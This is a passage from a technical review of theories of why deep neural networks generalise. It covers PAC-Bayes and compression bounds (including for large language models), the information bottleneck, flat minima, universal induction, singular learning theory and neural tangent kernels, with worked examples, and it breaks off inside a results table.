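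The proof covers constructed problems, and they allow that uniform convergence might still work for networks trained with weight decay. The proof also doesn't rule out a bound that limits only how far test error can exceed training error, because the network's error on the flipped set is higher than its test error. But they know of no easy way to make the existing tools one-sided, and they showed that even PAC-Bayes bounds, which look one-sided, are nearly vacuous in these settings.

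### Ranking thousands of networks

A complexity measure could be useful without giving a tight bound if networks with lower values generalise better. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested this for more than 40 measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks. Their main analysis used 2,187 CIFAR-10 networks, one for each combination of three values for seven settings, such as depth, width and learning rate. They trained the networks to about the same low loss, ranked them by each measure and compared that ranking with the ranking by actual generalisation gap, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical).

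The spectral bound scored −0.537, so networks with higher complexity by this measure usually generalised better. The number of parameters scored −0.175. The most successful measures used how far one can disturb the parameters before the training error reaches 10%, an idea related to flat minima. A version that scales the disturbance to each parameter's size scored 0.484. For comparison, the true gap scored 0.714 after Jiang and colleagues added random errors of about two percentage points to it.

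Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected that averages like these can hide failures. They compared 1.6 million pairs of networks, trained on CIFAR-10 or on photographs of house numbers. The networks in each pair differed in a single setting, and each of 24 measures was used to predict which had the smaller generalisation gap. Every measure had at least one change of setting for which all its predictions were wrong.

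Most measures predicted how the generalisation gap changed with the amount of training data, though some norm-based ones rose with more data, as in Nagarajan and Kolter's experiment. None reliably predicted the effect of changing depth. Their predictions for width were hard to judge because widening these networks barely changed the gap. Only 328 of 4,000 width comparisons showed a difference larger than the random variation between runs.

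Judging a measure by its worst case is a severe test. Dziugaite and colleagues accept that a useful theory may have a limited scope, and they want researchers to find out where each measure works. Their example is the support vector machine, a linear classifier that maximises its margin. One valid bound for it depends on the size of its weights, but doubling the weights after training changes the bound without changing any predictions. Small weights are a by-product of easy data and the training method, so they can indicate good performance without causing it.

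### What no formula can do

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that no formula that uses only the trained function, its function class and the training set can give a tight bound in every case.

Suppose there are only 10,000 possible images, each with a yes-or-no label, and a network flexible enough to produce any labelling trains on half of them. It learns a function that fits all 5,000. If this function is the true rule, its error over the 10,000 images is zero. If the labels of the other 5,000 images are random, it gets about half of those wrong, for an overall error of 25%. The function and the training set are the same in both cases, so the formula gives the same estimate, which must be wrong by at least 12.5 percentage points in one of them. The theorem shows that errors of this size affect about half of all combinations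 of learning algorithm and labelling rule.

A formula that also takes account of the algorithm uses more information, but it is still limited. An algorithm that learns some rules well in this setting must do badly on others, and the training data may not reveal which kind of rule produced them. Gastpar and colleagues calculated this limit for a family of arithmetical rules with eleven possible labels. For algorithms that favour part of this family, no estimate of the error is guaranteed to be within about 0.45 of the true value more than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss between the two possible error rates.

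These theorems rule out tight bounds that hold for every source of data, but not bounds that apply only to certain kinds of data or certain algorithms. Gastpar and colleagues recommend that theorists state such restrictions openly. They also acknowledge a debate about which published bounds their results cover. Most of the labelling rules in the proof look nothing like the labels people give to photographs, so the theorems are a good reason to expect that a theory of generalisation needs assumptions about data, but not to think that no theory is possible.

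### Bounds that are not vacuous

The best reply to these objections is that some valid bounds are informative. PAC-Bayes bounds start from the weighted bound that Wilson defends, but replace the single function h with a distribution Q over networks whose parameters are close to the trained ones. The quantity ln(1/P(h)) then becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between Q and P, which measures how much Q differs from P, a distribution chosen before training. If a network still works when its parameters are changed slightly, Q can be wide. The parameters can then be specified with fewer digits, so the bound is smaller.

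In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy searched for the distribution over network parameters that would make the bound as small as possible. They reported what they believed to be the first non-vacuous bounds for trained networks with more parameters than examples. Some of these networks had millions of parameters and at most a tenth as many training examples. Wilson notes that the bounds were non-vacuous for real MNIST labels and vacuous for noisy ones, as they should be. However, the bounds apply to a network that draws its parameters at random from the distribution, not to the single network that SGD found.

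Sanae Lotfi and colleagues obtained much smaller bounds through compression. In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022), they argue that compression alone can explain many of the ways networks generalise. Wilson cites their result for CIFAR-10, which limits the error of a model with millions of parameters to 16.6% with at least 95% confidence. The simple file-size bound would give such a guarantee only if a network with no training errors fit into about 500 bytes, the size of a short paragraph of text.

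Language models are harder to treat this way, because the words in a document depend on each other and the theorem requires independent examples. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) counted whole documents as examples. It reached non-vacuous bounds for models with nearly a billion parameters, but the compression was so extreme that the compressed models wrote poor text. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) instead counted individual tokens (words or pieces of words), by comparing the loss on each token with the loss expected given the preceding text. A training set has far more tokens than documents, so much milder compression was enough, and the method gave non-vacuous bounds for models with up to 70 billion parameters (LLaMA2-70B).

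### A bound for a language model, worked through

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, refined the token method and gave a worked example. Their model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and has trained on 20 tokens for every parameter, about the best ratio for a fixed computing budget. They compress it by rounding each parameter to 3 bits, which leaves eight possible values. The complexity per token is then:

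C = (1/20) × 3 × ln 2 ≈ 0.10

Finzi and colleagues round this up to 1/9. The loss is the same logarithmic one as for the digit classifier, in units called nats. Guessing at random has a loss of ln 50,000, or about 11 nats. The limit on the gap has four parts:

| Part of the bound | Formula | Nats |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity times the loss from random guessing | C × 11 | 1.22 |
| Cost of making sure that no token gets a probability near zero | √(2C) | 0.47 |
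| Scatter of the loss between tokens (about 0.1) | 0.1 × √C | 0.03 |
| Extra loss caused by rounding the parameters | measured | 0.10 |
| Total | | about 1.8 |

The training loss of such a model is around 2 nats, so its loss on new tokens should be at most about 3.8. The model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 14% during training, and the bound guarantees at least about 2% on new tokens, compared with 0.002% for random guessing. The bound is clearly not vacuous, but it is loose, since the actual gap between the loss on new tokens and the training loss is usually very small compared with the training loss.

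It also covers an easier case than the overparameterised networks whose generalisation was puzzling. This model has 20 times as many training tokens as parameters, so it isn't overparameterised, and the largest part of the bound comes from multiplying the number of parameters by 3 bits.

Finzi and colleagues tested the bound on Pythia, a family of open language models, rounding the parameters to 4 bits. Both the bound and the training loss fell as the models grew. With a fixed number of bits per parameter, C is the same at every size, so the improvement came from the smaller parts of the bound.

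They also estimated how much information a model takes in during training, without counting parameters. At the start, a short program and a random seed describe the whole network. Each training token then adds the model's loss on it at that moment minus the finished model's loss on it. The sum is an estimated limit on the information in the finished model. Across the Pythia family, this limit grew roughly as the square root of the number of parameters, so larger models held less information per parameter. At the sizes tested, this method gave looser bounds than rounding did, but the trend suggests it would give tighter ones from about 20 or 30 billion parameters.

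### Why does training find a compressible network?

Wilson, who worked on several of these language-model bounds, thinks they and their predecessors are enough to make sense of overparameterised networks. The unifying idea is a "soft inductive bias", meaning that a learner can represent almost any function but prefers simple ones that fit. Such a preference can have a stronger effect than a fixed rule. Convolutional networks have a built-in rule that shifting an image should shift its features in the same way, though flaws in how they sample images weaken it. Vision transformers don't have this rule built in, but after training they can follow it more closely than convolutional networks do.

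Nagarajan and Kolter point out that some compression bounds hold only for a compressed version of the network and are difficult to extend to the original. In the extreme case of their linear classifier, deleting the noise weights leaves a tiny classifier with an excellent bound, but no uniform convergence bound can extend that guarantee to the original. In *The shallow reality of 'deep learning theory'*, Hoogland (2023) goes further and calls margins, flatness, compression and PAC-Bayes "oversold", because they all treat robustness to noise as a stand-in for generalisation.

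Even a perfect compression bound would show only that if a network fits the training data and compresses well, it will probably generalise. This explains more than a test set does, because it identifies a property sufficient for good performance, but it doesn't explain why a trained network has that property. Networks that have memorised random labels don't compress well, so the reason must involve the data as well as the training method.

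Wilson cites experiments in which researchers drew parameters at random until they found a set with low loss. The resulting networks generalised about as well as those trained with SGD. This suggests that among the parameter settings that fit real data, those that generalise well greatly outnumber the rest, so training can find them without being specially biased towards them. Other work suggests that neural networks are biased towards patterns with short descriptions, and that real-world data tend to contain such patterns. If so, this match would explain a great deal about generalisation, but researchers would still have to derive it from the architecture and the data.

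Finzi and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their own work, writing that their information argument "falls short of explaining why the complexity is low". The argument starts from the observed training curve, and a differently shaped curve would have given a different amount of information.

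## Has any single principle explained why networks generalise?

Compression bounds don't explain why training produces a network that compresses well. Four proposals each offer a principle that might. According to the information bottleneck theory, training strips irrelevant information from a network's layers. According to the flat-minima hypothesis, training finds parameters that tolerate small disturbances. A third proposal is that networks favour functions that short programs can compute. The fourth, singular learning theory, is based on how many nearby parameter settings do about equally well. Experiments support parts of these ideas, but nobody has shown that any of them is the general explanation for why networks generalise.

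### The information bottleneck

Most of the detail in a photograph has no bearing on whether it shows a dog. In 1999 the computer scientist Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed that the best internal representation of an input keeps whatever helps to predict the label and drops the rest. They measured both with mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. If X is the input, Y the label and T the activity of a layer, the best representation minimises:

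I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

I(X;T) is the information the layer keeps about the input, I(T;Y) is the information it keeps about the label, and β sets how much the label matters.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, reported that networks move towards this optimum without being explicitly trained to do so. Each input was one of the 4,096 possible strings of 12 binary digits, so identifying it took 12 bits, while giving its yes-or-no label took only one. They trained small networks, with at most 12 units per layer, from 50 random starts and tracked how much information each layer held about the input and the label. The layers gained information about the label during the first few hundred passes through the data, then lost information about the input over thousands more.

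Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this compression phase to the randomness of SGD. Once the training error is small, the average gradient shrinks and the random differences between batches dominate. The parameters then move randomly among settings that fit the data, which tends to erase details the labels don't require. They believed this was "largely responsible for the absence of overfitting". But compression did not always help in their own experiments, where layers trained on only 5% of the strings also lost information about the label.

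The theory was attractive because any two architectures can be compared in bits, but it divided experts early on. In Communications of the ACM, Tomaso Poggio of MIT said that it might be wrong, or at least unable to explain the puzzles of deep networks, while Stefano Soatto of UCLA thought it was largely correct apart from some technical details.

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019, updated from a 2018 conference paper), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues reran the experiment with the original code and reproduced the compression phase. They then changed the activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input. The original networks used tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. With rectified linear units, which most engineers prefer, the layers gained information about the input throughout training and never compressed it.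 Larger networks trained on MNIST behaved the same way.

The difference comes from how researchers measure the information. If inputs vary continuously and a layer adds no noise, the true mutual information between them is generally infinite. To get a finite number, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby sorted each unit's activity into 30 equal bins between −1 and 1. Suppose a unit multiplies a random number from a standard normal distribution by its weight, then applies the tanh function. With a weight of 1, about 9% of the results land in the two outermost bins. With a weight of 100, about 99% do, and the bin shows little more than whether the number was positive or negative, which is one bit. As the weights grow during training, the measured information falls, even though the unit's exact activity still determines its input. A rectified linear unit has no upper limit, so large values don't pile up in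 one bin.

Saxe and colleagues also tested whether the randomness of SGD causes compression and whether compression causes generalisation. When they removed that randomness by computing each gradient from the whole training set, tanh networks compressed just as much. Networks with rectified linear units generalised well without compressing, and tanh networks trained on 30% of the data compressed while overfitting. The results did support a narrower version of the idea. In a task with 30 relevant inputs and 70 irrelevant ones, a linear network lost information about the irrelevant inputs while it was fitting the relevant ones, although its total information about the input increased.

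Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, avoided the measurement problem by using units that output only 0 or 1, which makes the information finite. But a layer of 20 units has about a million possible patterns, too many to estimate from MNIST's 70,000 images, so they mostly studied layers of ten. They trained 375 networks on four datasets. In most experiments, layers ended training with at least 25% less information about the input than at their peak.

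Compression was common, but its relation to accuracy was inconsistent. On CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between the information a layer kept and the network's accuracy was −0.64 for a standard LeNet-5, so more compressed networks tended to do better. For versions of LeNet-5 with different layer widths, it was +0.49, so they tended to do worse. Nothnagel and Geiger suggest that a layer can lose information either by dropping irrelevant details or by no longer distinguishing the classes.

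Supporters have tried to repair the theory. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) redefines the bottleneck in terms of synergy, the extra predictive power inputs have in combination. Under this definition, compression phases appear in many cases where the standard definition shows none. However, the results for binary networks suggest that a compression phase, even if measured well, is not enough to explain generalisation.

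A layer can look compressed even when the mapping that produces it has memorised the training set, so theorists made another repair, adding a term for how much that mapping depends on the training data. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove that this term cannot exceed the expected length of a description of the network's parameters, which is again a measure of the trained network's size. They estimate such a length much as Finzi and colleagues did for language models, by adding up how far the network's loss on each new block of examples during training exceeds the fully trained network's loss on the same block.

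The result, called the regret, had a correlation above 0.9 with the generalisation error on CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100. The loss on each new block is recorded before the network trains on it, so the regret already contains a measurement of generalisation, which makes the correlation less surprising.

### Flat minima and the rescaling objection

The main argument for why flat minima generalise also relies on short descriptions. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who developed the idea in the 1990s, defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of parameter space where the error stays roughly constant. If the loss remains low when a parameter moves by 0.1, one decimal place is enough to record that parameter. If the loss remains low only for changes of up to 0.001, recording the parameter takes about seven more bits. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic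 Parameter Estimation* (2026) notes that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had already cautioned that a minimum should be equally flat for every parameter if its description is to be short.

Nitish Keskar and colleagues revived interest in flat minima in 2016, when they found that networks trained with large batches did worse on new data and ended up in sharper minima, where a small change in the parameters could raise the loss a lot. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) identifies two assumptions behind the resulting explanation: that flat minima generalise better, and that gradient descent tends to find them because they occupy more of the parameter space.

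Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that the usual measures of flatness can change when the network's behaviour does not. A tiny network is enough to see why. It has one hidden unit and outputs b × max(0, a × x), and its only training example has x = 1 and the answer 1. When a is positive, the squared loss is:

L = (ab − 1)²

All positive pairs a and b whose product is 1 give zero loss and the same output for every x, so they generalise equally well. Sharpness is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction, which is the top eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Where ab = 1, the second derivatives are 2b² for a and 2a² for b, and the mixed derivative is 2, so the eigenvalues are 0 and 2(a² + b²).

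| a | b | Sharpness | Loss after adding 0.1 to b | Loss after raising b by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.1 | about 200 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.01 | about 20,000 | 100 | 0.01 |

The same rescaling works in larger networks of rectified linear units, because multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the next layer's by the same number leaves the output unchanged. Dinh and colleagues proved that any minimum with a non-zero Hessian has an equivalent minimum that is as sharp as one likes. Measuring flatness by the volume of the low-loss region also fails. In the example, that region follows the curve ab = 1 without end and has infinite area, so every minimum counts as infinitely flat.

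The objection proves that sharpness alone cannot determine how well a network generalises. Sharpness may still be informative about the minima that training reaches, because training does not land on equivalent parameters at random. At a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent is unstable wherever the sharpness exceeds 2/0.1 = 20, so even a tiny disturbance would drive it away from a = 10 and b = 0.1.

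Another measure, adaptive sharpness, is unaffected by rescaling because it disturbs each parameter in proportion to its size. All three networks in the table have the same value for it, shown in the last column. Measures of this kind had done well in Jiang and colleagues' comparison of small convolutional networks. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023), Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues tested adaptive sharpness on more modern networks, including 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet. Its correlation with test error was close to zero or negative. Sharpness mainly reflected training settings such as the learning rate, which can help or harm generalisation depending on the task. In several cases, networks in sharper minima did better on images that differed from the training data.

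Correlations can't settle whether flatness causes good performance, but changing the training method can give better evidence. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for parameters whose neighbours also have low loss, and it often improves accuracy on new data. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, investigated whether flatness explains the improvement. They proved that it does for some two-layer networks, because the flattest solutions must generalise. For others, some of the flattest solutions fail on new data, and so do methods that minimise sharpness. They also found cases where some of the flattest solutions fail but the same methods still generalise, so something other than flatness must be influencing training.

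In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) found that weight decay, data augmentation and even SAM often led to sharper minima, sometimes with better generalisation. They argue that sharpness depends on the function the network has to learn. In their synthetic tasks, a tighter boundary between two classes could make the minimum sharper even when the network classified new points perfectly.

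Theorems about flatness also have a limited range. According to *Flatness and Generalization* (2026), a bound that covers every minimum up to a given total curvature becomes vacuous once that curvature passes a certain threshold. Flatness has been more useful for inventing training methods than for explaining why networks generalise.

### Simplicity and universal induction

Flatness depends on how a network stores a function, so a more direct approach is to measure the simplicity of the function itself. Mingard and colleagues trained networks to learn rules for binary strings, and the networks did much better on simple rules than on complex ones. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) argue that some preference among functions is unavoidable, and that only one known preference is general enough.

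Their example is a function that takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns another number in that range. A learner sees that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11, and has to guess what 0 gives. About 288 quintillion functions fit the three observations, and they divide equally among the 19 possible answers. Most people would choose f(x) = x, which gives 0. But the function

f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), keeping only the remainder after division by 19

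fits just as well and gives 9. Classical learning theory recommends choosing from a small class of functions, but this doesn't settle the matter. The straight lines form a class of 361 functions, and the odd-looking cubic belongs to another class of exactly 361. Past experience can't settle it either without a further assumption that new problems will resemble old ones.

Ray Solomonoff proposed a general answer in 1964, known as Solomonoff induction or universal induction. Suppose a computer runs a program made of random coin flips, and let M(x) be the probability that its output begins with the string x. A program of k bits has a probability of 2^(−k), so a string that a short program can produce gets a high M. Solomonoff induction predicts the next digit by comparing M for the string followed by 0 with M for the string followed by 1.

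Its main guarantee takes only one step to derive. Suppose that some other method predicts the data well and has a program of k bits. M includes that method with a weight of at least about 2^(−k), so it gives the data at least 2^(−k) times the probability that the method gives. Taking logarithms:

total loss of universal induction ≤ total loss of the other method + k bits + a constant

If the program is 1,000 bits long, the extra loss over a million digits is at most about 0.001 bits per digit, ignoring the constant. This bound holds for every data sequence, whatever its source.

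However, a program's length depends on the programming language, and the constant can be large for specialised methods that use background knowledge. Ebtekar and colleagues deal with this by giving the computer access to everything the learner already has. Data then counts as simple if it has a short description given what the learner has. For someone with a copy of *Hamlet*, the title is a short description of the whole play. They prove that another method can then beat universal induction only to the extent that its code contains additional information about the data.

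No computer can carry out universal induction, so it serves only as an ideal standard. Calculating M would require knowing which programs will eventually produce more output, which no algorithm can determine for every program because of the halting problem. Limiting how long the programs run makes the calculation computable, but any computable predictor can still do infinitely worse than some rival that needs about the same computing time. Even an exact value of M would not give the test error of the digit classifier, because the guarantee compares one learner with others and doesn't promise that any of them will predict well.

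How closely neural networks approximate this ideal is an open question. Ebtekar and colleagues point to a 2024 proof by Gon Buzaglo and colleagues that functions a much narrower network could also compute occupy disproportionately large regions of a wide network's parameter space. If training lands in large regions more often, it will tend to find these simpler functions. They also cite a network that other researchers trained to approximate universal induction, using the output of random programs. But they acknowledge that nobody knows whether the preference for narrow networks extends to all short programs, or how it affects practical training methods.

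There are reasons to doubt that a preference for simple functions explains generalisation. A short program can repeat a loop a million times, but an ordinary feedforward network has to lay out every step in its layers, so the size of the smallest circuit may be a better measure of simplicity for networks than the length of the shortest program. The preference also depends on the training settings, as Mingard and colleagues found when they widened the range of starting parameters.

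A more basic problem is that any preference amounts to a preference for short descriptions in some language. Unless the language is fixed, simplicity looks like "a catch-all term for any possible preference we have", as Ebtekar and colleagues put it. Researchers can therefore test the claim that networks prefer simple functions only if they choose the measure of simplicity before they see which functions the networks learn.

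### Singular learning theory

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, which measures simplicity by the volume of good parameter settings. It concerns Bayesian learning, in which the learner assigns a probability to every setting and updates them as data arrive. Standard statistical formulas assume that different settings give different functions. Neural networks violate this assumption. For example, when a network's output depends only on the product of two weights a and b, every setting on the curve ab = 1 gives the same function. Statisticians call such models singular.

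The central quantity is the learning coefficient, λ. Take all the parameter settings near a minimum whose loss is within ε of the lowest value. As ε shrinks, their volume V shrinks too, and λ gives the rate. Apart from a logarithmic factor:

V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ

For one parameter with the loss θ², the settings with a loss below 0.0001 form an interval 0.02 long. For the loss θ⁴, the interval is 0.2 long. The coefficient λ is 1/2 for the first loss and 1/4 for the second, and a smaller λ means that more settings do nearly as well as the best. For two parameters with the loss a² + b², λ is 1. For (ab − 1)², it is 1/2, because the loss stays at zero along the curve ab = 1. λ is also the same at a = b = 1 as at a = 10 and b = 0.1, so the rescaling objection doesn't apply.

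In an ordinary non-singular model with d parameters, the learning coefficient λ is d/2, so 2λ acts as an effective number of parameters, one of the things Breiman wanted from a theory. Watanabe proved that if a Bayesian learner can represent the true rule, its expected loss on new data exceeds the lowest possible loss by about λ/n when the number of examples n is large. A model with a million parameters and a λ of 500 would generalise like an ordinary model with 1,000 parameters.

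The theory also describes a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. For large n, a Bayesian learner favours the region of parameter space with the lowest value of:

n × (training loss) + λ × ln n

Suppose one region has a λ of 10 and another has a λ of 20, but the second has a loss 0.002 lower. With 10,000 examples, the second region gains 20 from its better fit but loses 92 from its extra complexity, so learning favours the simpler region. With 100,000 examples, it gains 200 and loses 115, so learning favours the more accurate region. This switch can be abrupt, which might explain why some abilities appear suddenly during training.

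In the first post of a planned series, Hoogland considers singular learning theory the most likely route to a theory of deep learning because it links the structure of an individual network to the behaviour of the whole class of models. Readers replied that the real test was to predict non-trivial properties of actual networks, which the theory had not yet done. Hoogland agreed that the post had not presented enough evidence.

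The main dispute is whether results about Bayesian learning apply to gradient descent. A Bayesian learner weighs all parameter settings at once, whereas SGD follows a single path and may never come near the largest region. Researchers argued about this in the 2026 comments under *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, a follow-up to *Quick paper review*. One reader thought the theory had already explained generalisation, since simple functions fill more of the parameter space and SGD should find them first. A defender of the theory replied that it shows only that very large Bayesian models need not generalise badly, and does not explain why SGD does well. The defender expected Bayesian probabilities to govern much of what SGD does, but said the work to establish this had yet to be done.

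The random-search experiments Wilson cites give some support to that expectation, because they suggest that volume matters. But they don't show that λ is the right way to measure it.

A critic in the same discussion objected that the formulas keep only the terms that dominate when there are many training examples, while an overparameterised network has fewer examples than parameters. The omitted terms might determine which function the network learns. The defender answered that physicists routinely use such approximations, and that experiments have to show where they work. Another commenter pointed out that even if SGD behaved like a Bayesian learner, the theory would show that networks strongly favour some functions over others, but not why those functions suit real data.

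### Correlations without a general cause

According to Saxe and colleagues, the information bottleneck resembles flat minima in that an early correlation with generalisation held for certain networks and tasks but not in general. Compression can accompany better or worse accuracy on the same images, depending on layer widths, and sharpness can accompany either, depending on the training settings. Universal induction and singular learning theory have not failed in this way, but they have faced fewer direct tests. The universal prior M cannot be computed, and the main theorems about the learning coefficient λ describe Bayesian learners rather than networks trained by gradient descent.

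These results suggest that a single principle would have to take account of the data to explain generalisation, but they don't rule one out. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that the right measure of sharpness depended heavily on the data, even in a simple model where they knew what determined generalisation. They concluded that researchers do not understand this dependence well for realistic data.

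## What do the solvable models explain about real networks?

Another approach is to simplify a network enough to calculate its whole training run, including the effect of the data. Physicists have studied neural networks in a similar way since the 1980s, using mathematics developed for large numbers of interacting particles. They look for average behaviour instead of worst-case guarantees. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics recognised the link between physics and neural networks.

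Solvable models have explained why networks learn strong patterns before weak ones and produced a working rule for setting the learning rate. But the model that is easiest to analyse, an infinitely wide network, does not learn features. No solvable model yet describes a deep nonlinear network trained on natural data.

### Networks without nonlinear functions

A deep linear network has the layers of an ordinary network but leaves out the nonlinear function between them. However many layers it has, its output is a linear function of its input, so it does badly on complicated tasks. But its training is not linear, because its output depends on the product of the layers' parameters. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, found formulas for how such networks change during training.

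The smallest example has one input, one hidden unit and one output, which equals b × a × x. Suppose the inputs have an average square of 1, and let s be the average of the input times the correct output. The larger s is, the more strongly the input predicts the output. Apart from a constant, the loss is ½(s − ab)². With a very small learning rate, gradient descent becomes a smooth motion:

da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab)

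If a and b start equal, they stay equal. Let u = ab be the strength of the connection that the network has learned so far. The product rule then gives:

du/dt = a(db/dt) + b(da/dt) = (a² + b²)(s − u) = 2u(s − u)

When u is close to zero, the factor u makes learning very slow. Learning then speeds up, and levels off as u approaches s. The table shows how long this takes for a strong and a weak signal if u starts at 0.001.

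| Share of final strength learned | Time when s = 4 | Time when s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.76 | 2.35 |
| 50% | 1.04 | 3.45 |
| 90% | 1.31 | 4.55 |

When the network has half learned the strong signal, it has learned less than 1% of the weak one. This order comes from having two layers. With a single weight u, the equation would be du/dt = s − u, and both signals, starting from zero, would reach half their final strength at the same time.

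For larger linear networks, with many inputs and outputs, Saxe and colleagues used singular value decomposition to split the correlations between inputs and outputs into separate patterns, each with a strength s. If the inputs are uncorrelated and the starting weights line up with these patterns, each pattern follows the equation above independently of the others. The time needed to learn a pattern is roughly proportional to 1/s.

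They tested this on 32 items, each with 1,000 features generated from a branching tree. The formula closely matched a linear network that started from small random weights and a nonlinear network with tanh units, though they warned that the nonlinear match probably depended on the task. *Neural networks* describes later work in which deep linear networks reproduced several features of how children learn concepts, such as making broad distinctions before finer ones.

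Linear networks also give a partial answer to Breiman's question about poor local minima, because they don't have any. Their training can still slow down near saddle points, where the loss is nearly flat but can still be reduced. This may explain why nonlinear networks also go through long plateaus followed by sudden improvement. According to Simon and colleagues, nonlinear networks often learn simpler functions before more complex ones, much as linear networks learn strong patterns first. But linear networks can't explain how real networks learn features that no linear function of the pixels could compute.

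### The neural tangent kernel

Theorists can also keep the nonlinear functions and simplify the way the output depends on the parameters. Over a short enough distance, a smooth curve is almost straight. Near the starting parameters θ₀, a network's output on an input x is therefore approximately:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here ∇f lists how steeply the output rises with each parameter. If training uses half the squared error as its loss and takes tiny steps, the parameters move as follows, where the sum runs over the training examples xᵢ with correct answers yᵢ:

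dθ/dt = −Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)

Multiplying by ∇f(x) gives the change in the output on any input x, including one outside the training set:

df(x)/dt = −Σ K(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

The neural tangent kernel, K, measures how much correcting the network's answer on x′ also changes its answer on x. In an ordinary network, K depends on the random starting parameters and changes during training. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) proved that in the infinite-width limit, where the number of neurons per layer grows without bound, K is the same for every random start and stays fixed throughout training.

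With K fixed, the equation is easy to solve. The training error splits into patterns, and each shrinks as e^(−λt), where the rate λ comes from K. At time 5, a pattern with λ = 1 has shrunk to 0.7% of its original size, while one with λ = 0.01 is still at 95%. If every λ is positive, the training error goes to zero and the network cannot get stuck. Jacot and colleagues also saw these different rates as a reason to stop training early, since the network would then fit the main patterns in the data but not the slow ones, which may be mostly noise. In this limit, the theory therefore bears on two more of Breiman's questions, why training doesn't get stuck and when to stop it.

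The kernel K also helps explain generalisation. The architecture determines K, and K determines which functions the network learns easily, so theorists can calculate the network's inductive bias. Simon and colleagues report that such calculations accurately predict the average test error of linearised networks when they account for the structure of the inputs. These networks even show double descent. For a few years, the kernel looked like a promising route to a general theory.

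### Why the features stay frozen

The trouble is that an infinitely wide network of this kind does not change its internal features. A network with one hidden layer of n units shows why. Each unit has an input weight uᵢ and an output weight vᵢ, both random numbers of typical size 1, and φ is the nonlinear function:

f(x) = (1/√n) Σ vᵢ φ(uᵢx)

The n terms have random signs, so their sum is typically about √n. Dividing by √n keeps the starting output at a reasonable size. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, follow what happens in one gradient step with a learning rate of 1:

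1. The slope of the output with respect to uᵢ is vᵢφ′(uᵢx)x/√n, which is about 1/√n. Each input weight therefore moves by about 1/√n, and so does the activity of each hidden unit.
2. Each movement is proportional to vᵢ, and the output multiplies it by vᵢ again. The contributions therefore have the same sign and add up.
3. There are n contributions, each about 1/√n × 1/√n, so the output changes by about 1.

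With a million hidden units, each feature changes by only about 0.1%, but the output changes substantially. As the width grows, the change in each feature shrinks toward zero, yet the network still fits its training data.

This makes the limit a poor model of pretraining, in which engineers train a network on one task and reuse its features for another. Yang and Hu proved that in the kernel limit, a pretrained network does no better on the new task than one that starts with random parameters, even if engineers then retrain every layer. They also calculated the limit for Word2Vec, an early method that learns a list of numbers for each word from ordinary text. The lists for American cities and states were essentially random in the kernel limit, but cities were separated from states in a limit that allows features to change.

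*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) showed that the underlying cause of this behaviour, which it called "lazy training", is the scale of the model's output rather than its width. Multiplying a model's output by 1,000 means its parameters need to move only about a thousandth as far to fit the data, and the straight-line approximation holds over such a short distance. Almost any model behaves lazily if its output starts near zero and has a large enough multiplier. The usual choice of starting weights has the same effect in wide networks.

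### Kernels against trained networks

Frozen features would matter less if the kernel performed as well as the real network. In *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) found a way to calculate the kernel exactly for convolutional networks. They compared infinitely wide networks with ordinary ones of the same design on CIFAR-10, without data augmentation or similar aids. The table gives the percentage of test images each classified correctly. Pooling averages each feature over the whole image before the last layer.

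| Layers | Network | Kernel | Network with pooling | Kernel with pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.97 | 64.47 | 63.81 | 70.47 |
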